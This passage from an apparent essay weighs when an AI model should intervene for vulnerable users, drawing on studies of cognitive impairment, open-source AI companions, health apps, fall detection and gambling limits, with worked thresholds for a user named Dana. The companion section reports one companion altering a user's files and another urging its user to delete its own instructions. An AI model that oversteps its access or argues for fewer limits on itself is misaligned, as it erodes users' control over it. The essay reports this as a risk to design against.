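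None of these proposals lets users set a number, and few people would want to type in values for B and H. A company could ask an easier question: "If I texted Priya ten times because I was worried about you, how many false alarms would you accept?" Someone who answers "six" sets a threshold of 40%.

### People with cognitive impairment

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment, all aged 60 or over, who used AI tools for their health and daily lives. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on doctors and relatives for the other 14, who included everyone with severe impairment.

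Some of the tools required another person's approval before the user could act. One man with mild impairment tried to change a reminder's time, but the app needed a second person's face scan. Another user complained about having to consult his family on things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A woman found that the protective features had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people.

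Caregivers mostly favoured the same features as users. A doctor said that involving clinicians made people feel more secure, because somebody was accountable. A caregiver and a user could agree on how likely a mistake was and still want different thresholds for stepping in, since the caregiver worries about an accident and the user has to live with the approvals. If a company lets only caregivers configure the tool, it will probably underestimate the burden on the user.

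Complaints became rarer as impairment worsened. One man with moderate impairment said that the limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. A caregiver said a woman in her care "just does whatever she's told". Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that the design works, because people may have adapted, used the tools less or lost the ability to object.

They recommend giving users, especially those with mild impairment, a say in when oversight begins, and relaxing it for people who show sound judgement in low-stakes decisions. The study tested neither idea, and its participants came from health centres and hospitals, where families and doctors may be unusually involved. Still, it gives a strong reason to ask people early, because someone with mild impairment can say which decisions she wants to keep, but a few years later she may no longer be able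 to.

### People who configure their own companions

Some people already control nearly every setting of their AI companions. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects for AI companions and assistants, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Most of the women regarded their companions as romantic partners.

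Many of these programs wake up on a timer and let a model decide whether to message the user. They differ in what holds the model back:

- Sentient, an assistant, holds notifications during quiet hours, and ordinary code enforces this.
- GAIA, another assistant, has an instruction not to repeat an offer the user has declined, which works only if the model follows it.
- Leon, also an assistant, has a model judge whether a reply counts as a refusal. If so, the program makes similar suggestions less often.
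- dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on, sends whatever the model writes unless the model produces a specific marker for staying silent.

These programs could look alike in conversation, so a user cannot tell whether her "no" is binding. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so their findings describe how the programs should behave when run.

The interviews suggest that people often set limits only after something goes wrong. One woman made her companion's access read-only after it had altered files on her computer. Another required confirmation before it spent money. A third deleted much of her companion's instruction text because the companion had strongly urged her to. This did no harm, but an assistant that can argue for a lower threshold for stepping in could persuade a lonely or exhausted user to accept one. A company should therefore keep the assistant from arguing for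 more power, and have the user change these settings on a separate screen.

Ten enthusiasts from one social media platform do not represent ordinary users. They are probably better informed and more willing to adjust settings than most people, so it is more telling that even they tended to wait for a breakdown.

### Health apps that act at the right moment

Health researchers use the term "just-in-time adaptive intervention" for an app that offers support when a person seems to need it and can use it. HeartSteps, a well-known example, encourages walking. In a trial that Predrag Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019, 44 adults used it for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion suited to the time, place and weather. Users could pause the suggestions for a few hours.

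Suggestions raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 14% on average, though this difference could just about be due to chance. The increase was about two-thirds at the start of the trial but faded over the following weeks. If an assistant steps in often, B may likewise shrink because people stop paying attention.

A-CHESS, an app for people recovering from alcohol dependence, let users help decide when it would step in. Users could list places that were risky for them, such as a bar they used to visit, and the app would offer support when their phone came near one. David Gustafson and colleagues tested it in 2014 with 349 people leaving residential treatment. Over the following year, those who had the app reported an average of 1.39 risky drinking days in the past month, compared with 2.75 for those who had only the usual care. The trial shows that people in recovery will use such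 a tool and that it can help them, but not how much the location alerts contributed, because the app had many other features.

### Fall detection and the countdown

When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist and displays a message to check whether she is all right. If she does not move for about a minute, it starts a countdown with a loud alarm, then calls the emergency services and messages her emergency contacts. Apple turns the feature on automatically for people who give their age as 55 or over. In 2022 Apple added crash detection to the iPhone. At launch, the user had 20 seconds to cancel before the phone called the emergency services.

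Even when a phone counts down before calling for help, false alarms can burden emergency services. A fire department in Nagano, a skiing region of Japan, received 919 emergency calls between mid-December 2022 and late January 2023, and 134 of them were false alarms, mostly from skiers' iPhones. Skiers in helmets and thick gloves often did not notice the warning.

The countdown works because silence after a fall is strong evidence. Suppose a wearer has a 12% chance of being badly hurt, and that 60% of badly hurt people lie still for a minute, but only 2% of the others do. If she lies still for a minute, the chance that she is badly hurt rises to about 80%. Silence in a chat is much weaker evidence, because people put their phones down to sleep or eat. If 60% of users in danger stop replying for an hour, and so do 40% of the rest, an hour's silence raises the chance of danger only from 12%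 to about 17%.

An assistant should therefore not copy the countdown for every worrying message. It fits the rare case where a user reports an overdose and then stops replying, because unconsciousness is a likely reason for her silence. A suicidal user may also cancel the countdown because she doesn't want anyone to come, whereas someone who has fallen usually wants help and will cancel only if she doesn't need it.

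### Gambling limits that loosen slowly

Online gambling companies in Britain must let customers limit how much they spend. A lower limit takes effect immediately, but a customer who wants a higher one must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm that she still wants it. In Australia, the wait is seven days. British gamblers can also exclude themselves from all licensed gambling sites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot cancel early.

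These rules let people bind themselves without the clinical examinations that a self-binding directive requires. This is reasonable because a mistake would at worst stop an adult from betting for a while. The delay also means nobody has to assess the customer's capacity to decide tonight, because she can ask again tomorrow.

The evidence for voluntary limits is mixed. In 2019, Ekaterina Ivanova, Kristoffer Magnusson and Per Carlbring published a randomized trial of 4,328 new customers of a gambling site in Finland. Of those prompted to set a deposit limit, 45% set one, compared with 6.5% of those who had to find the setting themselves. But the prompted groups did not lose less money over the next 90 days. Many people may have chosen limits too high to restrain them.

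An assistant could use the same asymmetry for money, where it is clear which change is the cautious one, and delay a user's request to weaken a hold on her payments. The cautious change is not clear for trusted contacts, and a user who no longer wants the assistant to contact someone needs to be able to withdraw permission at once.

### Objections to letting users decide

*Position* concedes that defaults, labels and screen design can steer people who are free to choose. The Finnish figures show how strong this effect can be. If more than nine in ten users never open the settings, the company in practice chooses their threshold. It should ask everyone to choose one during setup. For those who skip this, it should default to steps that disclose nothing and take nothing from them, such as asking a question or giving a helpline number.

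People at risk may also opt out. In the survey of people who used AI for emotional support, those at highest risk were the least keen on crisis resources and human contact. A compulsory system would reach more of them at first, but some would stop using the assistant or learn what not to write. If a user has forbidden the assistant to text anyone, it can still keep asking about her safety.

Also, nobody can foresee every situation. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", which only postponed the decision, and someone setting a rule about late nights can't anticipate a new baby or a new shop. The best remedy is for the assistant to compare each user's behavior with their own past, let them mark exceptions, and ask before acting whenever there is time. A threshold still helps, because it limits what the assistant may do when it misreads the situation.

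The most serious worry is that companies will use these settings to avoid blame. After a death, a company could point out that the user had chosen a high threshold. Feng and colleagues found that people who build their own companions already make decisions that a platform would otherwise make, often with controls that the software does not enforce. But a user can only be responsible for a choice she could understand. A 40% threshold is meaningless unless about 40% of the cases the system rates at 40% are real. The company has to test this, publish the results and answer for errors in its detector, and letting users set the threshold should not relieve it of these duties.

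### Thresholds for Dana

Dana can work out thresholds for a manic episode by scoring each step in her directive. The scores below are invented, but they are based on what she cares about. She would hardly mind being asked about her sleep, but she would hate for her sister to worry over nothing.

| Step | B | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how she is sleeping | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Hold a large payment overnight | 40 | 10 | 20% |
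| Send her psychiatrist the agreed words | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Tell her sister about the holds | 20 | 60 | 75% |

She also needs to know how likely an episode is when her trigger fires. On the figures above, a general detector for mania would be right only about 6% of the time, which would justify only the question about sleep. Her own history is a better guide. With her permission, the assistant could check her trigger against three years of her old messages and payments. If one in ten nights with late messages was part of an episode, a single late night would justify the question but not a hold. Suppose the full trigger, four late nights in a week plus $1,500 of extra spending, would have fired five times, and three of those were the start of an episode. That 60% rate would justify the overnight hold and the message to her psychiatrist.

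A record of three out of five is not enough for the message to her sister. Dana would need something closer to a professional's judgement before that message is sent, and her directive already makes the assistant wait for two clinicians. With only five cases, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so she should check the numbers again after each episode and make the trigger stricter if it mostly catches busy weeks.

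Suicide needs separate scores, because the danger and the useful steps both differ. Dana might accept six false alarms in every ten texts her assistant sends Priya, but Trusted Contact has no setting for that. She could still tell her assistant to ask about her safety at the slightest sign of danger, since a needless question would do her almost no harm.

Dana can currently revoke her directive with one sentence on the first night of an episode. The gambling rules suggest a way to narrow this gap. She could have revocation immediately end all permission to send messages but leave the payment rules in force for another 24 hours. Her psychiatrist, who will already have received the first message, would then have a day to arrange an examination before the plan lapsed. If Dana was well and had changed her mind, she would lose little, because she could still release any overnight hold by asking.
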